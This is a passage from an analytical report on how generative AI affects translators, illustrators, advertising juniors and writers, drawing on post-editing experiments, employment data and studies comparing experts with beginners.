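Knowledge of the subject matters too. In a study by Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, 16 specialists in language technology and four translators or linguists corrected French machine translations of scientific abstracts from the specialists' field. The two groups' results differed significantly, particularly in terminology and fluency. The specialists, who often worked on abstracts of their own papers, also produced longer texts, with an average of 196 words, compared with 177 for the other group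 and 175 for the machine translations. An author knows what an abstract was meant to say and can add it, which a translator cannot safely do.

Trainees do notice problems with terminology. In *Evaluative Judgement in Teaching AI-based Translation* (2026), a classroom study, 19 of 22 student reports on AI translations mentioned such problems, and 15 mentioned accuracy. This is encouraging, but the reports leave out any errors the students missed.

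A machine draft can also improve a trainee's work. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I*, tested trainees at the end of their second year. The 16 who post-edited averaged 18.75 errors, while the 11 who translated from scratch averaged 22.77. This looks like the leveling effect that Crowston and Bolici describe. A machine draft had the opposite effect for experienced literary translators.

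### The draft as a corset

In *Creativity in translation*, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022) had two professional literary translators translate a Kurt Vonnegut short story into Catalan and two into Dutch. Each translated one half from scratch and corrected a machine translation of the other half, so that differences between the translators would not decide the result. Five other literary translators then reviewed the versions without knowing which method had produced each one.

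To score creativity, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral required a translation to be both new and acceptable. Two annotators marked 185 places in the story that call for more than a routine solution, such as metaphors, puns and slang. The reviewers counted a creative shift wherever a translation departed from the original there, for instance by swapping one image for another. They also gave each error 1, 5 or 15 points according to its severity, or none if it was trivial, and awarded "kudos" for exceptionally good solutions. The formula is:

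creativity score = 100 × (creative shifts ÷ 185 − (error points − kudos) ÷ 2,548 words in the story)

| Version | Creative shifts | Error points | Kudos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, from scratch | 82 | 31 | 5 | 43 |
| Catalan, post-edited | 65 | 66 | 3 | 33 |
| Catalan, machine only | 15 | 416 | 0 | −8 |
| Dutch, from scratch | 79 | 75 | 31 | 41 |
| Dutch, post-edited | 63 | 221 | 8 | 25 |
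| Dutch, machine only | 26 | 528 | 1 | −7 |

Subtracting errors per word from shifts per opportunity is somewhat arbitrary, and different weights would give different scores. But the post-edited versions had fewer shifts, more error points and fewer kudos in both languages, so no sensible weighting would put them ahead. Post-editing more than halved the typing but didn't save time overall. The Catalan pair got faster, but the Dutch pair got slower.

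A post-editor can fix one error and introduce another, as one line of dialogue shows. A character called Wehling asks, "What man in my shoes wouldn't be happy?" The Catalan machine version translated "in my shoes" literally, which made no sense. The post-editor changed it to "in my place", and all three Catalan reviewers counted this as a creative shift. But the post-editor also dropped the "not", which the machine had translated correctly, so Wehling now asks who would be happy.

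The translators felt the machine's draft had "primed or conditioned" them, and one compared it to a corset. A literary translator normally thinks of several ways to put a sentence and chooses one. With a draft on the page, she sees one version before she has thought of her own, and if it is passable she has little reason to look for a better one. The keystroke records fit this account. The translators paused for more than a second about 3,000 times when working from scratch and about 2,300 when post-editing, and Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suspect they used the extra pauses to search for solutions. The two Dutch translators disliked the machine's output more than their Catalan colleagues did, yet they changed less of it. They were new to post-editing and may have thought they were supposed to leave it alone.

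The translators still had their skills, since they did better work on the other half of the same story. They used those skills less when correcting machine translation, rather like the recruiters with automation bias. They may not have been able to tell the difference. One translator expected readers to find the two kinds of work identical, but reviewers thought different people had done them.

The experiment was small, with only four translators, and its reviewers often disagreed about individual errors. But earlier studies of translation into Turkish, German and Slovene also found that a machine's draft primes the person editing it. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral did not test showing translators the machine's version only after they had tried their own. That order might give translators some of the benefit of a second opinion without constraining their choices.

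### Novels and language models

The systems in that experiment were much weaker than current language models, whose unedited translations many readers now find acceptable. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 avid readers to compare published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with machine versions. Two AI agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produced the machine versions, reviewing and revising each other's work without a human post-editor. Two people read about 30 pages of each book in both versions. They preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, a result that could be due to chance. When they compared the same pages in passages of about 300 words, they chose the human version 522 times out of 772, a statistically significant difference.

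The readers could not reliably tell which version was which. They guessed right 17 times out of 30, and some relied on false clues such as dashes or the belief that an AI would not swear. They compared the two English texts without checking either against the original, so they could easily have missed a mistake like the one about Amelio.

The machine translation varied much more in quality within a single book than the human translations did, which may be the most awkward finding for an editor. An editor could read many good pages before reaching a bad one, and the plant operators Bainbridge described found it hard to stay alert in similar conditions.

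Other software is not yet a good substitute for that editor. All the automatic measures that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including language models used as judges, favored the machine translations that readers liked less. *Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) compared such measures with professionals' assessments across three genres and three language pairs, and also found that automatic evaluation does not assess creativity well.

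### Who is left to do the checking

Machine translation was reducing translators' employment well before language models arrived. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) report in *Lost in translation* that translator employment declined in the parts of the United States where more people adopted the Google Translate app. The research paper behind their column covers 695 local labor markets from 2010 onwards and uses an instrumental variable, a statistical technique, to separate the app's effect from other differences between places. A summary in Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) puts the loss at about 28,000 translator jobs that would otherwise have existed. Demand for foreign-language skills also fell in other occupations, which gives students another reason not to take a language degree.

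The decline has since steepened. According to the Financial Times, translators' share of US employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, with most of the fall in the last five years, and their typical pay is now consistently below the economy-wide average. These figures leave out freelancers, who have probably done worse. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

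Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse to do post-editing, and that less skilled people are taking their places. The newspaper calls this deskilling, which is accurate in the sense that post-editors as a group are less skilled than before. Low rates are enough to cause this, even if no individual translator loses any skill, because they drive away the people with the best alternatives. Some companies have also begun to drop the human check altogether.

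Elsewhere the job has become harder. In Ara Balears' *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession*, a translator who works for Swiss government agencies and NGOs says he now receives difficult texts because machines translate the easy ones. *Does training in post-editing affect creativity?* argues that translators will need to become more creative to show what they add. Both trends can be real, since a ministry and a subtitling agency run different risks when they publish a mistake. However, easy texts are the ones beginners can handle, and fewer of them now reach human translators.

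### After years of post-editing

To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test the same translators without machine assistance before and after several years of post-editing, and compare them with colleagues who kept translating from scratch. No one seems to have published such a study. Lesznyák tested the same trainees twice and found that they made fewer errors of every kind the second time, except in terminology, where errors increased both among those who post-edited and among those who translated from scratch. But trainees are still learning, and the post-editors worked from a machine draft during the test.

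Practicing translators' own accounts also describe unhappiness with the work and fear of losing skill more than actual decline. Čermoch says that post-editing has taken away everything he loved about the work, and others describe stress and exhaustion. One of the literary translators who worked on the Vonnegut story uses machine translation for ideas, but only in moderation, so as not to "intoxicate your brain". Another participant feared that handing over the creative part "will only make us dumber". The people voicing these worries were still translating well without the machine.

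## Creative jobs and tasks since 2022, and the loss of entry-level posts

Translators had been losing work to machines for years when ChatGPT and the first popular image generators appeared in 2022, but illustrators, copywriters and film editors mostly had not. A sudden fall in employment among these three groups since then might be a sign that generative tools are replacing them. But much else happened to their industries in the same four years, which makes the cause of any fall hard to identify.

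### Creative employment in the United States

The United States has lost more than 200,000 jobs in media, film and other creative industries since 2022, about 50,000 of them in the most recent year. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, the economics writer Politano (2026) found losses this heavy and long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, almost a third of the industry's total, and publishing lost more than 70,000. Employment in broadcasting, streaming and graphic design had been fairly stable before it began to fall too.

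Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, attributes the figures to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That headline goes well beyond what Politano claims. He says it is extremely difficult to prove how many of the jobs AI took, partly because media companies keep quiet about using it, fearing a public backlash and weaker copyrights. He also lists other causes: mergers between Hollywood companies, production moving abroad, and audiences moving to people who make videos for social media. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades.

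Timing also counts against the AI explanation, at least in film. Strikes by writers and actors stopped much of Hollywood's production for months in 2023, soon after a streaming boom had pushed employment unusually high. Video generators could not yet produce footage that a studio would use.

Politano's best evidence that AI is causing job losses is that every part of the digital arts is shrinking while in-person entertainment keeps growing. This is suggestive, but a shift of audiences to social media would produce much the same pattern, because people who make videos at home compete with television channels, not museums. Otis College (2026) divided the change in California's creative employment into national, industry and state-specific parts. The industry and state parts dominated, so the general economy was not the main cause. But the industry part would include the effects of AI along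 with every other problem that film studios and publishers have had.

These counts cover people on a payroll. The evidence of AI's effect on freelancers is better, because researchers can compare demand for different kinds of work on the same platform before and after a tool appears. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) draws on two such studies. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that demand fell most for coding, writing and image generation, which the tools do best. Within about eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding had fallen by roughly a fifth relative to posts for more manual work. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost both contracts and earnings, and that top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and possibly worse.

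That last result weighs against the expectation that easier drafting will make good judgment more valuable. However, both studies cover early tools, and some clients may have returned to experienced freelancers after seeing what the tools produced.

Adobe, which sells Photoshop and generative tools, reports more positive figures. In its *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026), US job postings for creative professionals rise by 8 percent, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to about 11,300 in April 2026. But the September postings came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the April ones from the data company Revelio Labs, because Indeed had changed its policy in between. Slightly better coverage by Revelio could by itself produce an 8 percent rise, and employers may also advertise more in spring than in autumn. Adobe lists "Creative hiring is up" as its first key finding, although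 it discloses the change of source and accepts that postings are not hires.

Politano's figures are stronger evidence than job postings of how many people have creative jobs. A shrinking industry still has to replace some of the people who leave, so even a real rise in postings would not contradict his figures. AI probably explains part of the fall in creative jobs, and more of it in writing and graphic design than in film, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

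### From making to choosing and checking

Adobe's April 2026 survey of 1,433 working creatives in the US and Britain gives more detail about their daily tasks. Among American photo professionals, 58 percent made substantial use of generative AI to remove background distractions, 50 percent to combine images and 45 percent to retouch color and tone. Almost half of American video creators used it for visual effects. Brainstorming was also a popular use, and 85 percent of American creative professionals felt positive about AI's effect on brainstorming.

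Few creative professionals used AI for camera work or for working with other people. Among American video professionals, 13 percent used it substantially when filming and 8 percent when planning camera and lighting setups. Fewer than a quarter of creative professionals used it when reviewing work with collaborators.

Adobe concludes that AI has sped up the beginning and end of a project, and that the middle has expanded to take up the time saved. The middle consists of selecting, directing, talking to clients and taking responsibility for the result, which is close to what supervision means here. This is plausible, but the evidence that the middle has grown comes mainly from interviews. The survey asked people where they used AI and how they felt about it, not how long each task took, and records of working time are still missing.

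The interviews also include people who protect their own creative practice. One creative director has his team think up ideas for a client before giving the brief to an AI. If the AI comes up with any of the same ideas, the team starts again. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral did not test a similar approach for translators, in which they would work before the AI does. Another creative director said that AI had made him draw more. Some clients also protect creative practice unintentionally. An art director may use AI to mock up an advertisement, but her clients don't allow AI-generated people in the finished version, so someone still has to photograph real ones.

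By contrast, a film director described having to prepare pitches within two or three days, and several people were losing social media work because clients now generated it themselves. They called the results "AI mid", meaning acceptable but not excellent. Adobe sees this as a sign that standards are falling for low-stakes work. When clients generate this work themselves, beginners also have fewer jobs on which they can safely make mistakes.

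Freelancers describe a harsher version of the same change in interviews that Rajpal is still preparing for publication. They say that clients generate routine work themselves, notice that it sounds machine-made or contains mistakes, and then hire someone to check and fix it for less than they used to pay for original work. Research that Rajpal cites suggests one reason is that people pay less for AI-assisted work, even when its quality is the same, because they think it took less effort.

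Rajpal argues that freelancers who repair AI output lose skill in two ways. The job becomes one that clients think almost anyone can do, and the hours a content writer once spent learning to write now go into removing a machine's errors. An employee might still learn from training or colleagues, but a freelancer learns mostly through paid work. Rajpal expects the repair work to disappear too as models improve, leaving people without their old craft or a new one.

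This position paper's argument about skill is partly a prediction. The interviews are evidence that clients offer different work at lower prices, but not that a writer who has spent a year repairing drafts writes worse afterwards. Rajpal acknowledges that catching fluent mistakes takes skill. A writer might learn a lot from repairing bad drafts if someone paid for enough time to do it properly.

In music, people might have to check an enormous amount of material. By October 2026, the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer has kept more than 42 million such tracks out of its recommendations since it launched its detection software. If an average track lasts three minutes, about 560 people would need to listen for eight hours a day to hear every new track once.

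No one will hire people to check all the AI-generated uploads, and mostly no one needs to, because these tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of listening on Deezer. The number of uploads is also a poor measure of the effect on musicians' jobs, since most people who upload generated tracks have no producer or client to satisfy. But it does show how checking changes when music costs almost nothing to make. Software sorts the uploads by origin without judging their quality, and listeners are poor at noticing the generated tracks that reach them. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that 74 percent of streaming users believe they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's own data indicate that 57 percent of people do.

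### Trainees and young workers

If experienced people do more of the choosing and checking, their successors need a way to gain experience. Studios have traditionally given juniors many of the tasks for which Adobe found heavy AI use, such as cleaning up backgrounds.

The clearest figures on trainees come from British advertising, where the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), a trade body, surveys its member agencies every year. The IPA (2026) found that 43.4 percent of responding agencies employed graduate trainees, apprentices or school-leaver apprentices in 2025, down from 56 percent in 2024. This is the share of agencies with any trainees, so it would not change if an agency cut its intake from ten to one. The survey is fairly complete, with returns covering 88 percent of the estimated staff of all member agencies, according to Research Live's *UK advertising industry headcount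 declines, finds IPA census*.

Figures on age fit the same pattern. The agencies employed 2,936 people aged 25 and under in September 2025, 19.2 percent fewer than a year earlier, while their total staff fell by 6.8 percent. This group made up less than 14 percent of the workforce in September 2024 but accounted for 38 percent of the net fall in staff.

The losses were also much worse in creative agencies, which make advertisements, than in media agencies, which plan and buy the space for them:

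| | Creative and other non-media agencies | Media agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Change in staff, 2024 to 2025 | −14.3% | +2.4% |
| Change in vacancies | −47.2% | −34.7% |
| Staff turnover | 27.6% | 21.7% |
| Expect to cut staff because of AI within a year | 30% | 10% |

Only 8 percent of all agencies said they had already cut staff as a direct result of AI, which suggests that most of the fall had other causes. However, this figure may leave out agencies that gave a junior's tasks to an image generator and then didn't replace the junior who left, since they might not describe that as cutting staff because of AI.

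Advertising was also hiring fewer young people before generative tools could have had an effect. Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* (2026) cites US figures from *The Cost of the Shortcut*, a report that the British design and advertising charity D&AD published in August 2026. People aged 20 to 24 held 10.5 percent of advertising and public relations jobs in 2019 and 6.5 percent in 2024. That period includes both the pandemic and more than half of ChatGPT's first two years, so these two figures can't separate their effects.

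The most careful study of young workers, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers the whole American economy. It uses monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million employees from ADP, a payroll company, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed groups about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

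This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened since. The usual rival explanation is rising interest rates, since expensive borrowing makes firms hire less. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that interest rates affect hiring in general but don't explain well why entry-level workers lost so much more. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

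Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of the occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. SIEPR, a policy institute at the same university, says in *What is really happening to jobs?* only that the hard market for new graduates may be partly due to AI.

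The 19 percent is also an average over very different jobs, including software development and customer service, so a junior illustrator's chances could be better or much worse. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports a finding that may be more useful for creative work. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge people can write down and teach from a textbook, while it rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. Employers seem willing to pay for experienced workers' judgment but less willing to hire beginners who have yet to develop it.

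There seems to be no shortage of applicants. Adobe estimates that about 12 million American adults are training to move into creative work, roughly three times as many as the country's creative professionals and creative students combined. More than half of them have no formal creative education, and 77 percent rate generative AI as very or extremely important to their plans. Adobe warns that they may mistake fluency with AI for creative craft. If fewer studios hire juniors, more of them will have nobody to correct that mistake.

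### What creative leaders believe

The evidence that the missing jobs taught people to judge comes mostly from the opinions of people who run creative businesses, not from these counts. A D&AD report (2026) drew on conversations with 197 creative directors, founders, producers, lecturers and others. Its chapter "The work was the training" argues that juniors developed their instincts by repeatedly producing layouts, first drafts and mockups, which AI now does. A professor told the researchers that no one will replace today's juniors and mid-level staff when they move up, so the industry seems to be "eating itself from within".

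The leaders know what juniors in their studios used to do and whether anyone does it now. They are less reliable on whether that work was necessary, because nearly all of them presumably learned their trade by doing it, and few could have watched anyone become a good creative director without it. They also had limited time to explain, since the conversations averaged about 25 minutes and totaled 82 hours.

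D&AD predicts a shortage of senior staff in 2031 because of the juniors who were not hired in 2025. This follows if agencies promote only from within. They could instead recruit freelancers, career changers or people from other countries, but those recruits would still need to have learned the necessary skills somewhere.

Not everyone in the industry blames AI. In Creative Bloq's *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?* (2026), Tyler Berry, who co-founded a design agency, says the state of the industry and the economy matters more. Jeff Bowerman of Dept says the agency has slowed junior hiring because work now moves so fast that new people have to be useful at once. Training them takes time and energy, and hybrid working makes it harder. The article reports that 13 of 100 job listings were entry-level, but without an earlier count we can't tell whether that is a decline.

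According to IPA's *Supercharging young talent in the AI age*, a survey of more than 14,000 British advertising employees found that junior staff were the least likely to use generative AI regularly, partly because much entry-level work is still hands-on. This is some evidence against the idea that AI has taken over juniors' tasks, and the juniors who have jobs may be getting more practice than D&AD's leaders fear. But the survey could not include people whom agencies never hired, and senior staff may now be using AI to do the work those people would have done.

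For its second report of the year, published on November 30, D&AD surveyed 3,444 students and recent graduates. Of these, 43 percent said the role they had trained for only partly exists in the form they expected. Although 73 percent felt prepared to enter the industry, only 14 percent were very clear about what a job at a creative agency involves from day to day. More About Advertising's *Creative roles change in the time It takes students to prepare for* adds that 65 percent thought the industry had become harder to enter. They most often blamed a lack of contacts and a lack of experience.

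In the same report, 64 percent of 45 practitioners, or about 29 people, said AI has significantly changed junior roles where they work. Some of them said that routine tasks that used to develop creative judgment are changing or disappearing. Their accounts are useful evidence about particular workplaces, but they can't replace the IPA's count of agencies with trainees.

D&AD also has data that depends less on people's memory, drawn from more than 10,000 entries to its own awards. Entrants declared some use of AI in 27.6 percent of them, more than double the previous year's share. According to Media Marketing's *D&AD warns that the creative industry is accelerating its work* (2026), generative AI featured in 56.2 percent of the entries that declared AI but in only 44.7 percent of those that also won a prize. Entries that declared generative AI therefore won about two-thirds as often as those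 that declared only other kinds of AI. The judges may have disliked generated work on principle, or agencies may have used generative AI on weaker campaigns. In either case, expert judges didn't reward generated work simply for looking finished.

### Attempts to keep the training posts

D&AD proposes to rebuild the junior role around critique, taste and knowledge of the culture, rather than restore the old job. Trainees would learn by explaining what is wrong with drafts instead of producing them. D&AD's chief executive, David Patton, says the difficulty is that bad work used to look lazy but is now competent, polished and generic, so trainees have to learn to tell competent work from excellent work while competent work is everywhere.

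Several agencies say they are changing their training accordingly. Publicis Groupe UK and Kingston University have identified three skills to teach, including deciding when to rely on AI and when to step in. Laura Boyle, Publicis Groupe UK's head of emerging talent, warns that unless something replaces the routine tasks, agencies risk creating people who are very good with AI but lack judgment. Jim Kelly, head of planning at Story Agency, tells beginners to keep away from the computer while they are looking for an idea, and to see being stuck as a sign that they have exhausted the obvious ideas.

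Amanda Singleton runs Brixton Finishing School, which prepares young people for jobs in advertising. She argues that juniors develop judgment through repetition, observation and feedback, the last of which Bainbridge also stressed. Singleton wants AI to take over administration so that managers have more time to coach juniors, but this depends on managers using the time that way. In D&AD's November report, some workplaces say they have less time and capacity to look after juniors. Its August report found that 70 percent of agencies had not changed what they charge even though AI had made the work faster, and D&AD concludes that most of the gain has gone to clients.

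Some of the money for training is already there. Large British employers pay an apprenticeship levy, a payroll tax that they can spend on training apprentices. The IPA estimates that its members leave more than 85 percent of their levy unspent, with creative and other non-media agencies spending 9 percent and media agencies 20 percent. Dept uses a more traditional paid internship, which has 25 interns and draws about 350 applicants. It usually creates places only when it can later hire the interns as juniors.

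These are mostly plans. No agency seems to have published a comparison of juniors trained through critique and juniors trained by making the work, so the new roles are promising but unproven.

American television writers tried to protect junior posts by contract. A series traditionally had a writers' room, where a group planned the season and beginners learned from experienced colleagues. Junior writers then learned to produce by following their episodes through filming. Streaming companies increasingly hired a few writers for a few weeks and let most of them go before filming, which kept juniors away from the set. Staffing was one of the issues in the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike.

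The resulting contract set a minimum size for many writers' rooms. A season of seven to twelve episodes generally needed at least five writers, unless one person wrote it all, and studios had to keep some writers on during production. Under the contract, AI-generated text is not literary material, so a studio couldn't use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit. Post-editors of translations have no such protection. But the minimum applied to writers in general, so a studio could meet much of it with experienced people, and nothing obliged it to teach the juniors it did hire.

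Employment still fell sharply. The guild counted 42 percent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous one, with a drop of 46 percent for junior writers and 40 percent for senior ones. The strike took up part of that season and studios were also ordering fewer series, so the fall is a poor test of the staffing rules, which apply to each show and can't offset a drop in the number of shows. The contract expired in May 2026 and has been replaced. It lasted less time than most beginners need to learn to run a series. The rules may have kept a junior writer in some rooms that would otherwise have had none. Finding out would require comparing the staff of similar shows before and after 2023, then tracking how many of those juniors went on to run their own rooms.

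## Whether trained artists and writers get more out of the tools than beginners

The loss of training posts would matter less if untrained people did as well as trained ones when both used generative tools. Researchers can test this by giving both groups the same tool and comparing their work. If the tool has replaced craft training, the groups should do about equally well, which would be leveling in Crowston and Bolici's sense, whereas the trained group should do better if expertise keeps its value.

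### Artists and laypeople with the same image generator

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional visual artists with 49 laypeople. The artists had been active for 22 years on average. The laypeople matched them in education and in whether English was their first language, so neither factor could easily explain a difference in results. Everyone wrote prompts for Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, an image generator that returns pictures within seconds.

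In the copying task, participants saw a picture and tried to reproduce it as closely as possible with the generator. In the creative task, they tried to generate a picture as different as possible from the one shown, but the researchers had fixed the opening words of the prompt. If the prompt began by asking for a photo of a gray Mini Cooper, for instance, the participant had to add words that would make the result look different. Each task had four pictures, and participants had two minutes and a limit of 30 words for each prompt. The generator then returned four variants, and the participant chose one. Participants could not revise their prompts or retouch the pictures.

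A program called CLIP scored the images by converting each one into a long list of numbers. Images that look alike or show similar things get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, and ranges from −1 to 1. Identical images score 1, so a high score was good in the copying task and bad in the creative one.

The artists did slightly better than the laypeople on both tasks. Their copies scored 0.03 higher and their creative pictures 0.02 lower, with lower scores being better on the creative task. Typical scores were around 0.8 to 0.9. Whether a participant was an artist explained about 3 percent of the variation in copying scores and 1 percent in creative scores. The best individual pictures in both tasks came from artists.

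Crowston and Bolici had found no study in which better prompting gave experienced people an advantage, but this one comes close. Artists were more likely to specify a style, which helped, while previous experience with AI made no reliable difference. The artists may also have been more motivated. The researchers invited them through their own networks, and 22 percent waived the €3.75 fee, whereas the laypeople came from a website that pays people to take part in studies. The creative score measures distance, not quality, so an ugly picture could score very well.

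Eisenmann and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that can interpret images, write prompts for the same generator in the same tasks. Its copies were about as close as the artists' and beat the laypeople's by 0.04. In the creative task, it beat the artists by 0.05 and the laypeople by 0.07, although people still made the best single pictures. A layperson could probably have matched the artists by asking a chatbot to write the prompt. Craft training may therefore be easier to replace in prompting than in any other part of supervision.

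The experiment is a weaker test of judgment because the four variants were nearly the same, with an average similarity above 0.9. Artists were no better than laypeople at picking the best one, but an art director sorting forty different layouts has much larger differences to judge.

### Stories and advertisements

An earlier experiment with writers found stronger leveling. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for either one three-sentence idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1 percent and ratings of usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was) by 9 percent.

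The least creative writers gained most in Doshi and Hauser's study, which measured creativity beforehand by asking for ten words as different from one another as possible. For low scorers, five AI ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7 percent and ratings of how well written the stories were by up to 26.6 percent. This brought them level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing. But a high scorer is not necessarily a trained writer, so these results show the tool making up for a lack of ideas, not a lack of craft. The writers did not seem to notice the improvement, since those with AI ideas rated their own stories about the same as those without.

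In advertising, who benefited depended on how people used the tool. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, had experts and nonexperts write ad copy and measured its quality by clicks on social media. When a language model commented on a person's draft, nonexperts wrote better ads and came closer to the experts. When the model wrote the draft, nobody gained much and the experts did worse. Chen and Chan attribute this to anchoring, the pull of a first draft, which the literary translators had also felt. A small gap between experts and beginners can therefore mean either that the tool helped the beginners or that it hurt the experts.

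### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have also found that AI narrows gaps in performance, at least in everyday writing. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which an AI assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap between people with more and less education, in both the content and the writing of their answers. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines a tool that helps people write cover letters when they bid for jobs online. Workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better than average gained less than half as much from it as the average worker.

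*Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) reports a similar pattern in architecture, though the finding is exploratory. The tools helped novices develop concepts for buildings but did little for advanced learners, perhaps because generic pictures got in the way of ideas they already had.

*AI and jobs*, a review of such experiments by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), suggests some caution about the leveling results. It found that novices tend to gain most on simple tasks, which more than 70 percent of the experiments used, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. Some of the novices' gains may also come from "passive pasting", in which people submit the AI's text unchanged and can score well without supervising it.

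Skill with the tool may also matter more than knowledge of the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit from the model. People who could get useful answers from it, filter them and check them gained the most, while those who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. However, the participants, who stood in for early-career workers, may have differed too little in prior knowledge for its effect to show.

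No one seems to have repeated the comparison between artists and laypeople with a 2026 image generator. Current tools can follow longer instructions and change one part of a picture at a time. These abilities might help laypeople, who could word their prompts less carefully, or give artists more ways to use what they know.

### How a good tool hides poor judgment

Beginners could produce finished work nearly as good as experts' and still be much worse at supervising the tool. Suppose an image generator makes a serious mistake in one poster out of twenty. An art director catches and corrects 80 percent of these mistakes, and a beginner 20 percent. Of every thousand posters, 50 would be faulty, and the art director would let 10 of them through and the beginner 40. Then 99 percent of the art director's finished posters and 96 percent of the beginner's would be free of serious mistakes, and a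 client might reasonably pay them the same.

Now suppose they take on a kind of poster that the generator gets wrong half the time. With the same skills as before, she delivers 90 percent sound posters and he delivers 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but the relationship behind them is general:

gap in finished work = the tool's fault rate × (expert's catch rate − beginner's catch rate)

The gap therefore narrows whenever the tool improves, even if the beginner has learned nothing.

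Results from other kinds of work fit this fairly well. According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), AI has narrowed performance gaps where it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliably good. It has widened them or done harm where users had to decide for themselves what to accept. In one study the paper cites, consultants with AI were less likely than those without it to reach the right answer on a task beyond the model's abilities.

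For a café flyer, 96 percent may be good enough, and the owner would be right not to pay extra for an expert. Whether paying more makes sense depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how often the tool makes one, and whether the buyer can tell who the expert is. If a tool makes most cover letters good, an employer can't easily tell from a letter who writes well, and an agency that hires based on AI-assisted portfolios would have the same difficulty.

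### Work that grows alike

Some faults show only when several pieces of work are compared. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories written with AI ideas were better on average but also more alike, which a writer who saw only her own story could not have noticed. Access to one AI idea made a story more similar to the others in its group by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories.

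In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference when AI did all the writing. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, handled each stage. On average, readers rated the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35. But the AI stories were much less varied. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt, was 0.19 for the AI stories and 0.53 for the human ones. Two of the AI stories, written separately, featured a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

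When revising, people often dropped or transformed parts of the plot, while the AI mostly paraphrased and elaborated. In one human chain, the first draft departed from the prompt and described a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person rewrote it as a story about an AI's first moments of consciousness, and its creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

Newer models still write stories that are more alike than human ones. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) found this consistently when they compared human stories with those of ten models, including some of the most advanced. Neither telling a model what to avoid nor making its output more random made the stories much more varied.

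Li and colleagues also tested people in single roles in an otherwise automated process. When a person planned the story, the results were as creative as the all-AI stories and more varied. When people did the revising, the stories became more varied but less creative. Having people only write reviews added much less variety. These results support the creative director who has his team think up ideas before the AI does. They give less support to having people improve the work at the end, although the people in the study were not trained editors and the readers who scored the stories were not experts.

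Craft training may add variety. In Eisenmann and colleagues' creative task, the artists as a group produced more varied pictures than either the laypeople or GPT-4o's prompts did. Comparing pictures one at a time would miss this variety. The research is still narrow. According to *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of tools, tasks and people.

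### What designers do with their expertise

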